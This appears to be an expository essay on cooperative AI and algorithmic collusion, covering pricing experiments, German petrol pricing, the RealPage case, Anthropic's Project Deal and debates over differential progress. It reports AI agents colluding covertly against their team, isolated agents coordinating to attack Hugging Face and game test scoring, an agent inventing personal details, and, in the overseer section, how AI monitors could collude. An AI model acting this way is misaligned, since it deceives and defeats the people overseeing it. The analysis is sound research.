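The agents in the pricing and auction experiments of Fish and colleagues could not talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude, and they conclude that collusion might be worse in real markets than in their own experiments. Talking should help most with settling on one particular price with an unfamiliar agent, which the rematched Q-learning programs had trouble doing.

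In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a private channel by comparing the same team of agents with and without one. Instead of competing, the agents share a task, such as scheduling patients across hospital departments or dividing up software jobs, and the researchers can calculate how well each possible plan serves the whole team. Collusion here means that some members coordinate to divert the team from its goal.

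The audit has two parts. The first uses the agents' actions to calculate each agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The researchers subtract the colluders' average regret from the average regret of the others. If two suspected colluders each fall 1 point short of their best result and the other four agents each fall 3 points short, the colluders' advantage is 2. In the second part, a language model scores the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

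The two measures often give different results. Some agents agreed in writing to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained at the team's expense while their messages looked innocent. An audit of messages would also miss any that agents managed to hide from it.

| | Models whose advantage rose | Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher |
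|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instructions to maximise the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from results like those in the first row that most models have some propensity to collude without prompting. The count alone is weak evidence for this. If a private channel made no difference, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half of the models, and it would rise in 11 or more of the 19 about one time in three. It would rise in 15 or more only about one time in a hundred, so the effect of the instructions is much harder to attribute to chance.

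Their example messages are consistent with this. With no special instructions, one agent privately tells another which job it is taking and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good colleague would. With the instructions, an agent proposes that the two of them nudge the others towards the heavy work and keep the light jobs for themselves. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

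Watching the team's overall result isn't enough to catch collusion either. In the hospital task, the researchers told some agents to benefit their own group while leaving the team's total unchanged. When the group included the agent that controls shared supplies, it usually did better than the other agents, and the team did about as well as one with no colluders. Without that agent, groups often failed. Aggression didn't help much. In one test, simply telling the group to maximise its reward gave it a larger advantage than encouraging deception and manipulation.

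Two of the countermeasures the researchers tried, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, reduced collusion significantly. Neither prevents honest coordination, but both depend on someone having access to the messages or the records. The audit also relied on the researchers knowing in advance which agents might be colluding and what the team was supposed to achieve. Competing firms have no such common goal, so an auditor of a real market would need some other benchmark, such as an estimate of the competitive price.

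### Capability, cooperative skill or instructions

Agents need some general capability before they can collude, since a seller that can't find a profitable price by itself is unlikely to maintain one with a competitor. Before running their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five language models as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. The other models never found it, partly because Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs.

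Past that point, more capability didn't bring more collusion in the one comparison available. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit wording with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than GPT-4. The firms charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.2, an index of about 0.43 (or 0.6 using the median profit), whereas GPT-4 had come close to 1. The tendency to collude remained after two years of progress. However, the newer agents also had a different kind of memory, and two models are too few to show a trend.

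The evidence is strongest for the effect of instructions, because researchers varied them while keeping the model the same. Changing a phrase or two raised GPT-4's profits from about halfway between competitive and monopoly levels to nearly the full monopoly level, and in an auction from almost nothing to a substantial amount. The instructions didn't tell the model to collude. A merchant may also learn nothing by asking a model about its intentions. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to form a cartel, it answered that it wouldn't.

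None of these experiments measured cooperative skill separately from a model's other abilities, so its role is harder to isolate. But collusion collapsed when Q-learning programs met a new partner, and when a Q-learning program couldn't read a language model's signals. An agent better at understanding strangers and establishing trust with them might well have colluded in both cases. If so, poor cooperative skill protects customers in mixed markets, and improving it would remove some of that protection.

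These experiments can't measure the benefits of cooperation, because the firms had no way to share know-how, agree on a common standard or do anything else together that would have made their products cheaper or better. The only way to cooperate was to keep prices up, so a more cooperative seller could only do harm.

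## Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers can rerun a simulated market with different sellers. In a real market, they usually have to work out afterwards who used which software and whether prices changed for some other reason. But they learn about systems that firms chose to buy and customers who paid real money.

### Petrol prices in Germany

German petrol stations have to report their price changes to a public authority so that drivers can compare prices. The reports also let stations watch each other's prices and give economists a detailed record. Software that sets petrol prices with AI became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the record to study what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

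There is no public list of stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from four markers: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each marker, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, and about 20% of stations qualified. Some of these weeks will coincide by chance, since every station has a week of sharpest change. But most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when software companies were promoting the new tools, which suggests that the method found real adopters.

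Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and one whose competitor is about to close might adopt it and then see its margin rise because of the closure. To deal with this, the researchers used differences in support from brand headquarters, which makes stations more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local competition. They couldn't observe this support, so they estimated it from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. The method fails if headquarters did something else at the same time that raised margins, such as taking tighter control of prices.

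Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, summarised the results of the accepted paper in an article for competition lawyers. Together with the published abstract, they give this picture:

| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters | about 15% higher |
| Adopters with no local competitor | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations where only some adopted | no increase |
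| Markets of two or three stations where all adopted | almost 40% higher than where none did |

In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues (2020) estimated the two increases at 9% and 28%, so the pattern is more certain than its exact size. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 15% rise in that margin adds about 60 cents to the cost of a 50-litre tank, and a 40% rise adds 1.60 euros.

The comparison with local monopolies is the study's best evidence about the cause. Pricing software can raise profits without weakening competition, for instance by predicting when drivers are in a hurry and charging them more. That should also help stations with no competitors, but their margins didn't rise. So the software seems to have changed how stations competed.

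Clark and Ershov also report that once all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. They compare this to strategies that punish or match price cuts.

As in the repeated games, a fast response from a rival can make price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, earning 24 euros an hour. One cuts its price by a cent a litre and takes all the other's customers, so it earns 42 euros an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then earn 21 euros an hour, and the lower price lasts another 12 hours. If the rival takes four hours to respond, the first station gains 72 euros and then loses 36, so the cut is profitable. If the rival's software responds within ten minutes,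 the first station gains 3 euros and still loses 36.

Margins rose only where every station adopted automated pricing. This may be because, if one of two stations still sets its prices by hand, the other can undercut it and keep its customers for hours.

It is less clear how much cooperative skill this requires. A one-line rule could watch prices and match cuts without any theory of mind. The software also doesn't need to communicate, since each station can see the other's prices in the public record. The study is good evidence that pricing software can soften competition in a real market, as it did in simulated ones, but much weaker evidence that the software did so by learning to understand its rivals. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

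The study also couldn't determine whether competing stations had bought the same software. If they had, the supplier might have coordinated their prices itself, as American tenants accuse a rental software company of doing with rents.

### RealPage and shared pricing software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Many of the landlords compete with each other, and they gave RealPage unpublished information about their rents. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that legal experts were concerned this could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Tenants then brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, and also sued six large landlords.

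The Department of Justice and RealPage reached a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage has to stop using landlords' confidential data to help competitors set rents, and has to remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align competitors' prices. A monitor will oversee the company for three years (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price*, 2025).

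RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. According to the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage and the Department of Justice agreed to settle without a trial or a ruling on any question of fact or law. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina is continuing its own case.

In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in the tenants' class actions (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The money comes from 41 firms, which deny wrongdoing. RealPage is not one of them, and the tenants' case against it continues, according to the Swedish news report *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* (Realtid, 2026).

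No court has decided whether the software raised rents. Firms settle partly to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the size of the payment is a poor measure of what tenants lost. Lawyers disagree about how much will change. *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes detailed restrictions, with different limits on the data RealPage uses to train its models and the data it uses to recommend rents. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from the law firm Taft, says landlords can mostly carry on as before.

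#### Sharing information and aligning prices

The settlement covers both shared data and features that align prices. A simple example shows why the two differ. Suppose two landlords own identical flats. Each has an empty flat half the time, and neither will accept less than 1,500 a month. One tenant is looking and will pay up to 2,000.

If software shows each landlord whether the other has an empty flat, a landlord without a competitor charges 2,000, while two landlords with empty flats undercut each other down to 1,500. Whenever at least one flat is empty, the tenant pays 1,833 on average. If neither landlord knows about the other's flat, each does best by picking a rent at random between 1,750 and 2,000, with odds the other can't exploit. The tenant again pays 1,833 on average. In this example, sharing the information doesn't raise rents, although in other markets it might.

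Now suppose the software recommends 2,000 to both landlords whenever they have empty flats. If both follow the recommendation, the tenant always pays 2,000. But a landlord who knows the other will ask for 2,000 can ask for 1,990 and be sure of getting the tenant. Landlords will keep following the recommendation only if something discourages them from going below it, so a feature that makes rents hard to lower matters more here than the data does.

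How much the software can raise rents also depends on the share of apartments it covers. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. Tenants there could still rent from landlords who didn't use it, which would limit any increase unless those landlords raised their rents too.

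#### Why a shared supplier differs from agents that learn to collude

The tenants allege a kind of arrangement that economists call hub-and-spoke collusion, in which competitors (the spokes) don't need to talk to each other because each deals with the same company (the hub). People do the cooperating when they sign up, hand over their data and follow the recommendations, so the hub's software doesn't need to infer what rivals intend, earn their trust or punish them. In the simulated markets, by contrast, each firm had its own Q-learning program, which learned by itself to retaliate.

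The difference also matters for remedies. A regulator can cut off a hub's data, inspect its contracts and appoint a monitor. Cutting off confidential data would not affect two petrol stations that rely on public prices.

Two states have passed laws about shared pricing software since the Department of Justice sued RealPage. In October 2025 New York barred landlords from basing rents on recommendations from software that pools several landlords' data. That month California also amended its antitrust law to cover "common pricing algorithms" in any industry. These are pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Under the amended law, firms may not use such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

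Neither law is aimed at separate programs that learn to collude. Clark and Ershov explain that adopting such a program would be legal in most jurisdictions, because competition authorities look for communication between firms, and these firms don't communicate. Some economists have proposed that authorities examine the pricing rules instead, since a program's rules, unlike a human manager's, are written in its code. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high.

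Such a test would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since customers want a station to cut its price when a rival does. It would have to check whether the station raises its price again once the rival gives in, and whether expecting this response stops the rival from cutting its price at all. With a learned model, an examiner would probably have to infer this from the program's behaviour, because the rule isn't written in the code.

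### When agents deal with each other

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers. The investigators thought that the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, so cooperation was part of the cause.

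The benefits are easier to see in agents that bargain for people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran for a week among 69 of its employees. Each had a budget of 100 dollars, and the company's language model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then advertised the goods, haggled and agreed on prices in ordinary language, without checking with the people they represented. Afterwards, the employees met to exchange the goods.

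The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. This shows that agents can find trades that people are content with. It doesn't show how much people gained, because 4,000 dollars is only what changed hands. (One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.)

#### Stronger and weaker agents

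Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, and their deals did not count. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants didn't know about this until afterwards.

| Measure | People with Opus compared with people with Haiku |
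|---|---|
| Deals completed | about 2 more per person |
| Price received for the same item | 2.68 dollars higher |
| Price paid for the same item | 2.45 dollars lower |
| Fairness rating (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

The price differences are large relative to the median sale price of 12 dollars. Each of the 69 people took part in about 5.4 of the 186 deals on average, so someone whose agent did 2.50 dollars worse on each would lose about 13 dollars in total. This fits the simulated negotiations in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where users of less capable agents lost money to stronger agents.

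An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38 dollars. As in the house sale, the better agent only moved money, here 27 dollars, from the buyer to the seller.

Extra deals are different, since a new trade can benefit both sides. But the Opus users may have got some of their extra deals at the Haiku users' expense, by reaching a willing buyer first. The four markets produced 782 deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186, while the other three averaged about 199, even though two of them included weaker agents. These totals don't suggest that stronger agents increased trade, though four markets are far too few to settle the question.

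The people with weaker agents seem not to have noticed. Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, though such a small survey could also have missed a modest preference. The fairness ratings were almost identical, even though these participants, unlike ordinary customers, could compare what different agents had got for them.

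Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. After accounting for these participants' higher asking prices, Anthropic found that the instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The model mattered more than the instructions. If this holds elsewhere, people won't be able to make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain harder.

The setting was also friendly, since the participants were volunteers who knew each other and Anthropic was testing its own product on its own staff. Even so, one agent made up details about its life, such as having just moved into a new home, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog. Nothing suggests it did this for gain. A buyer who relied on such details would still be misled, and in a market of strangers, sellers would have more reason to use agents that invent them.

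### Which cases come to light

The public record documents more harm than benefit, partly because harm attracts investigators. Prosecutors and journalists looked into RealPage because tenants might have been overcharged. When two agents reschedule a delivery to suit both firms, there is usually no lawsuit or investigation to document it.

Suppose agents make 1,000 agreements, of which 950 are good for everyone and 50 harm outsiders. If one in five of the harmful agreements becomes public but only one in a hundred of the good ones does, the public learns of 10 harmful agreements and 9 or 10 good ones. About half of the publicly known agreements are harmful, although 95% of all the agreements were good.

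Other biases cause the record to understate harm. Companies choose which of their trials to publish, and evaluators usually study projects that were meant to do good, such as the trial of AI-supported discussion in Camden. Some harms may also go unrecorded because the people harmed can't detect them. A driver can't tell that they paid 1.60 euros too much for a tank of petrol, and a seller can't tell that their agent sold a bike too cheaply. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, note that information about firms' pricing software is rarely available. The German study was possible because a law made stations publish their prices, and most markets have no such law. Few studies have found higher prices elsewhere, but this is weak evidence that pricing software is harmless there.

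Even where the harm or benefit is clear, the record seldom shows which skill produced it. A petrol station that buys pricing software gets faster reactions, better demand forecasts and closer monitoring of its rivals all at once. Opus differs from Haiku in general ability as well as in bargaining, so it may have sold the bike for more because it understood the buyer better, or because it asked for more. Haiku listed a lab-grown ruby at 40 dollars and let buyers talk it down to 35, while Opus listed the same ruby at 60 and got 65 after several people bid.

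Anthropic assigned models at random, so its experiment shows that the choice of model caused the difference in prices. The petrol and rental evidence can't establish causes as firmly. To learn about a particular skill, researchers could run the same kind of market with a single model and give only some pairs of agents an extra ability, such as a way to prove what their owners would accept. They would need to record each person's true limits in advance to tell whether the ability increased the total gain or only changed how it was divided. They would also need to measure the effects on people outside the deal.

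## Deciding which cooperative skills to advance

Researchers and funders have to choose what to work on long before anyone has run the experiments that would show which choice is best. They disagree about whether AI systems should gain cooperative skills early, late, or whenever those skills emerge on their own.

### Early, late or by itself

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe compared two routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that is better than people at most tasks. On one, AI systems become very good at cooperating while still unremarkable at subjects such as materials science. On the other, they become superhuman at materials science but remain amateurs at cooperation. Dafoe prefers the first route because, he argues, faster science brings disruption as well as benefits, and people may not be able to adapt unless they get better at solving cooperation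 problems. For example, if a new material made long-range drones very cheap, governments might have only a year or two to agree on limits, and arms treaties often take longer than that.

Advancing cooperative skills early helps only if the people who need an agreement are the ones who get them. If drone smugglers adopted AI negotiators faster than foreign ministries did, advancing these skills early would worsen the problem the agreement was meant to solve.

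Some safety researchers prefer the second route because they expect socially simple systems to be easier to manage. A system that is very good at chemistry but can't predict what its operators will notice is less likely to outwit them. Dafoe associated this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, though he said he couldn't speak for them. Yudkowsky has proposed a similar idea called a "behaviourist genie", a powerful system designed not to model human minds.

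In 2019, safety researchers gave more detailed reasons for building systems without models of people. One is that a system that knows what convinces its inspectors can make their approval much less reliable, even if they are as careful as before. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to plan a new ward, and one in ten of the plans it could produce is good. Inspectors approve 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. If the system knows nothing about the inspectors, an approved plan is good half the time. If it knows what they find convincing, and this raises the approval rate for its bad plans to 50%, an approved plan is good only one time in six.

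Another reason is that mistakes do more damage in a system that has information about what people care about. OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. A system without information about the raters' dislikes could not have failed in this way, though it could have failed in many others.

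Critics of this approach reply that an AI system needs to know a lot about people to do anything useful for them. It is also very late to apply it to today's leading systems, because language models learn from text that people wrote and already match people on some tests of theory of mind. It remains an option for specialised systems, such as one that only designs materials.

The case against modelling people also doesn't apply to every cooperative skill. An agent could be very good at making deals with other programs by reading their code and still not know what a human inspector finds convincing. Someone could therefore support research on commitments between programs while opposing research on theory of mind.

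#### The by-product view

Dafoe described a third position, which he associated with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. He said they agree with him that AI systems need to cooperate well, but expect this ability to come as a by-product of general capability, so nobody needs to invest in it specifically. Dafoe calls the extreme version the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that cooperative skill will keep growing with general capability until AI systems can solve the world's coordination problems, so people only need to make AI safe.

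Christiano's own written comments are more modest than the label "by-product" suggests and closer to Dafoe's position, since he does not advise leaving the matter to general progress. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, argued that making each AI system do what its user wants won't be enough to protect humanity, because the systems will also have to fit together in a society. Christiano replied in the comments that such systems might help people negotiate and draft agreements. But he also ranked improving institutions directly and making AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society among the most important kinds of work, though he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do either.

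A stronger form of the by-product argument is that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, an owner can ask an uncooperative system to design a more cooperative successor. The system has a reason to do so even if it cares only about its owner, because the successor can make deals with other systems designed in the same way.

The weakness of this argument is that the system may already have made a foolish commitment in a commitment race, which its cooperative successor would inherit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that people can't safely leave the problem of failed bargaining to AI systems, and that developers are better placed to coordinate on a solution. One plausible reason is that developers can negotiate before they know whose system will be stronger. Two firms with equal chances of ending up ahead may both accept a rule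 that splits gains evenly, but once one has pulled ahead, it has no reason to accept that rule.

Dafoe also gave reasons to doubt that AI systems will easily trust each other. He pointed out that people in two democracies can read each other's newspapers, which makes their governments fairly transparent to one another. AI systems might instead let each other inspect their internal workings, but a system that is bargaining has good reason to refuse.

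The best available evidence against the by-product view is that two strong coding agents did much worse together than one did alone, though this was with 2025 models. Even if cooperative skill always catches up eventually, it could lag during the years when countries and companies most need agreements.

### Collusion among overseers

AI systems that are better at cooperating could collude when people rely on them to monitor each other or to vote on whether an action is safe. Dafoe himself ranks this objection among the largest.

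Suppose three overseers check every action of a powerful system, each misses 10% of dangerous actions, and one alarm is enough to stop an action. If their misses are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they miss the same actions because they had the same training, one in ten does. If they agree to let every action through, all of them do.

Developers can reduce shared blind spots by training the overseers differently. Dafoe explained that this also makes collusion harder, because the systems may not share a background or want the same things. But agents with cooperative skill can make deals without sharing goals, as a buyer and a seller do, so these differences provide less protection as AI systems get better at bargaining with strangers.

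A disloyal AI overseer takes a risk when it proposes a conspiracy to another system, because that system may report it. Suppose the overseer gains 1 if the other system agrees and loses 9 if the other system reports it. It should then make the proposal only if it thinks the chance of agreement is above 90%. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, could help it identify a willing partner before saying anything. Verification could let it prove its disloyalty in private, which would make it easier to trust. So these skills are dangerous between overseers, even though they look helpful between governments. Developers could make collusion riskier by planting loyal systems that pretend to be willing partners.

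Leaving AI systems bad at cooperating, as this objection might suggest, would protect people only while the systems stayed bad at it. The agents that joined forces against Hugging Face in July 2026 found a way to cooperate even though OpenAI's evaluation was supposed to isolate them. It may be wiser to assume that AI overseers will be able to collude and to make them less willing to.

Dafoe wants the field to spend a significant share of its effort checking whether advancing cooperative capabilities is beneficial, but he still favours the programme for the sake of global coordination. Whether one shares his view probably depends on whether it seems more likely that people will lose control of AI systems that work together, or that countries and companies with obedient AI systems will fail to agree.

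### Changing the order of arrival

Differential progress means advancing some cooperative skills ahead of others, rather than all or none of them. The reasoning is that the harm a technology does can depend on what else exists when it arrives. Fast cars, for example, do less harm if seat belts already exist.

Suppose AI agents that can make believable threats will be common in year 6, and a reliable way for online platforms to block such threats will exist in year 8. Each year without protection does 10 units of harm. A research project could change these dates in several ways:

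| Effect of the project | Threats arrive | Protection arrives | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 6 | year 8 | 20 |
| Protection comes a year sooner | year 6 | year 7 | 10 |
| Both come a year sooner | year 5 | year 7 | 20 |
| Protection comes a year sooner, threats two years sooner | year 4 | year 7 | 30 |

In the last row, the project sped up protection but still did harm, because people learned more from it about making threats than about blocking them. A project on commitment between AI agents could easily have this effect.

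However, nobody knows the dates in advance. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges in its course that differential progress is easier to recommend than to achieve, and that nobody has a clear answer yet to what it would mean for cooperative AI. Protective technologies are hard to identify before the danger appears. For example, it might have been difficult to see the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents. Research done too early may also protect against a kind of AI system that nobody ends up building.

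Delaying a skill is harder than speeding one up, because of the competitive pressure to adopt new technology that Dafoe describes. If one laboratory refuses to build persuasive agents while its rivals build them, it will mostly just lose customers. This suggests that funders will usually do better by speeding up protection than by trying to delay a profitable skill.

Critch argued that even purely protective research can fail to make people safer. If a company will launch a purchasing agent as soon as swindlers fool it in fewer than 1% of deals, research that makes agents harder to fool brings the launch forward, but the product is no safer on the day it goes on sale. Christiano objected that developers weigh several qualities at once. A company that can make its agent more reliable might accept a slower one, and its customers would end up with a safer product. Critch answered that reliability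 so dominates these decisions that one can roughly treat it as the only factor. They did not resolve the disagreement, which matters a great deal for differential progress because, if Critch is right, much safety research mainly changes the launch date.

Governments have more ways than researchers do of changing the order in which AI capabilities are developed. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note that its author calls work in progress, proposes that an international project restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, while governments encourage helpful ones through grants, prizes and promises to buy a product once it exists. The helpful capabilities include forecasting, policy advice and identifying mutually beneficial trades and treaties. The note argues that a country can benefit when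 its rival also has deal-making AI, which is not true of most military technology.

Deal-making AI seems to be in both countries' interests, but two powerful countries could use it to divide a smaller neighbour's fishing grounds. Forethought raises a different risk, that someone could adapt a permitted system to do prohibited things. An agent that finds trades for two governments would need little adapting to help two cement companies collude.

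### What a funder asks for

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which started with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, has made differential progress its official policy. It chooses projects that are important for the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, that researchers can make headway on, and that nobody else is likely to do. It looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support.

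In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation mainly seeks proposals for work that defines, measures and explains these capabilities. Applicants can offer rigorous arguments about whether a capability is desirable, in general or under particular conditions. They can also study what happens when agents differ in ability, or whether beneficial capabilities can be developed separately from undesirable ones. The foundation says it is particularly likely to fund measures that distinguish desirable capabilities, or uses of them, from undesirable ones. It expects to fund research into how these capabilities arise only if the research aims at general conclusions about causes.

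The emphasis on measurement seems sensible for a small funder, since the companies that build AI systems spend far more on improving them. The foundation's policy is to advance the beneficial skills ahead of the dual-use ones, but by still paying people to find out whether this can be done, it also admits that it doesn't yet know.

The foundation's course advises researchers to consider the risks each time they choose a direction or publish a result. It tells them to err on the side of caution and consult colleagues who care about safety, because publication often cannot be undone. The advice is reasonable, but it relies on the judgement of people whose careers depend on the research going ahead. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a survey that Critch helped write, went further by listing possible harmful side effects for each research direction, so that readers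 could check the reasoning.

### Measuring cooperative intelligence

Differential progress needs a measure, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a project has advanced the beneficial skills more than the dangerous ones. Clifton and Martin made this argument and presented early work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence in a seminar announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022). People in the field often define cooperative intelligence roughly as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner.

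A score based on this definition would depend on which environments the testers chose. For example, the ability to commit to cooperating if the other player does raises social welfare by 2 in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When the players are firms and their high prices cost customers 3, the same ability lowers social welfare by 1. With one test of each kind, the ability scores 0.5 on average and looks beneficial. If more than two-thirds of the tests involve cartels, the score is negative. To choose the mix, testers would need to know how often each situation will arise in practice, which is close to what we hoped to learn from the hypothesis about cooperative skill. The choice of partners matters as much, since testing agents only with copies of themselves would overrate those that extort simpler learners.

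Tests also influence what people build. Dafoe regards benchmarks as a public good for the field, because a benchmark gives many teams a target to compete on. If the target counts only the players' joint payoff, the teams will compete to build agents that collude at outsiders' expense, as cartels do. Including customers, rivals and other outsiders in the score would be easy in a simulation, and would do more to steer the field than a warning in the accompanying paper.

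#### Separating cooperation from control

Researchers have taken a different approach to measurement by studying delegation games, in which people send AI agents to act for them. This approach separates problems of control, where an agent doesn't act on the preferences of the person it represents, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together.

Suppose two farmers share a well, and each has an agent that negotiates when to pump. The numbers show how much each farmer gains:

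| What goes wrong | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The agents can't reach a deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents try to pump as much water as possible, which floods the fields | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| The agents count farmer 1's gains three times | 70 | 10 | 80 |

In the last row, the agents cooperate perfectly and each wants exactly what its farmer wants. They still choose the worse deal, because 3 × 70 + 10 is more than 3 × 50 + 50. The researchers call this a failure of calibration. They proved that the total loss to the people can't exceed the sum of three terms, one for failed cooperation, one for agents that want the wrong things and one for poor calibration. This bound guarantees a good result only when all three are small.

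The result implies that better cooperation lowers the most people can lose, but doesn't always lower what they actually lose. If each agent secretly wants to run up its farmer's bills, the two might arrange a scheme that costs each farmer 40. Agents that couldn't make deals with each other couldn't arrange it. This supports those who want to solve the problem of control first. Dafoe's side can reply that even perfectly loyal agents leave the farmers with nothing if they never reach a deal.

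The model includes only the farmers and their agents, so none of the three terms would count the loss to a downstream village that loses its water. The measure would have to cover outsiders too before a funder could use it to detect collusion.

The model is also hard to apply because it requires writing down what each person and agent wants. This is easy with a few outcomes, but a real negotiation can have more outcomes than anyone could list, and an AI agent's preferences have to be estimated from its behavior.

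### Skills that are coming anyway

People who work on cooperative AI often answer the dual-use worry by pointing out that companies are developing these skills anyway, because they want the AI agents they sell to understand customers and bargain well. On this view, researchers in the field don't add to the danger by studying these skills, and they try to promote the good uses.

This defence is sound, but it weakens the case for the work as much as the case against it. If theory of mind would improve just as fast without the field's research, then that research did neither harm nor good by improving it. The research can do good without doing harm only when it does something companies would not, such as measuring who gains, finding defences, or building versions of a skill that protect outsiders. The foundation's criterion of neglectedness also implies that funding a skill companies are eager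 to build is a poor use of charitable money, even if the skill is harmless.

Critch applied this reasoning in 2020, when he scored ten research areas by how much contributions to them would help humanity avoid catastrophe. He also estimated how neglected each was and would be in 2030. The scores include these:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
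| Training several agents together by trial and error | 2 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Combining many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Understanding the inner workings of AI models | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Holding the makers of AI accountable | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Training several agents together is the area closest to cooperative AI, and Critch rated it low because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought its most useful projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts. But he warned that the same projects could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude humans, who might gradually be replaced by machines that cooperate better and faster.

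Critch called his scores entirely subjective, and they predate today's language models. His reason for preferring the other areas is more durable. He argued that research helps most when it shows that a demand people will later make of AI companies is technically possible to meet, because companies can then no longer say that nobody knows how. A reliable test for pricing programs that punish price cuts would help in this way. It would let regulators require something they currently can't, without making any program better at colluding.

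### How laboratories treat manipulation

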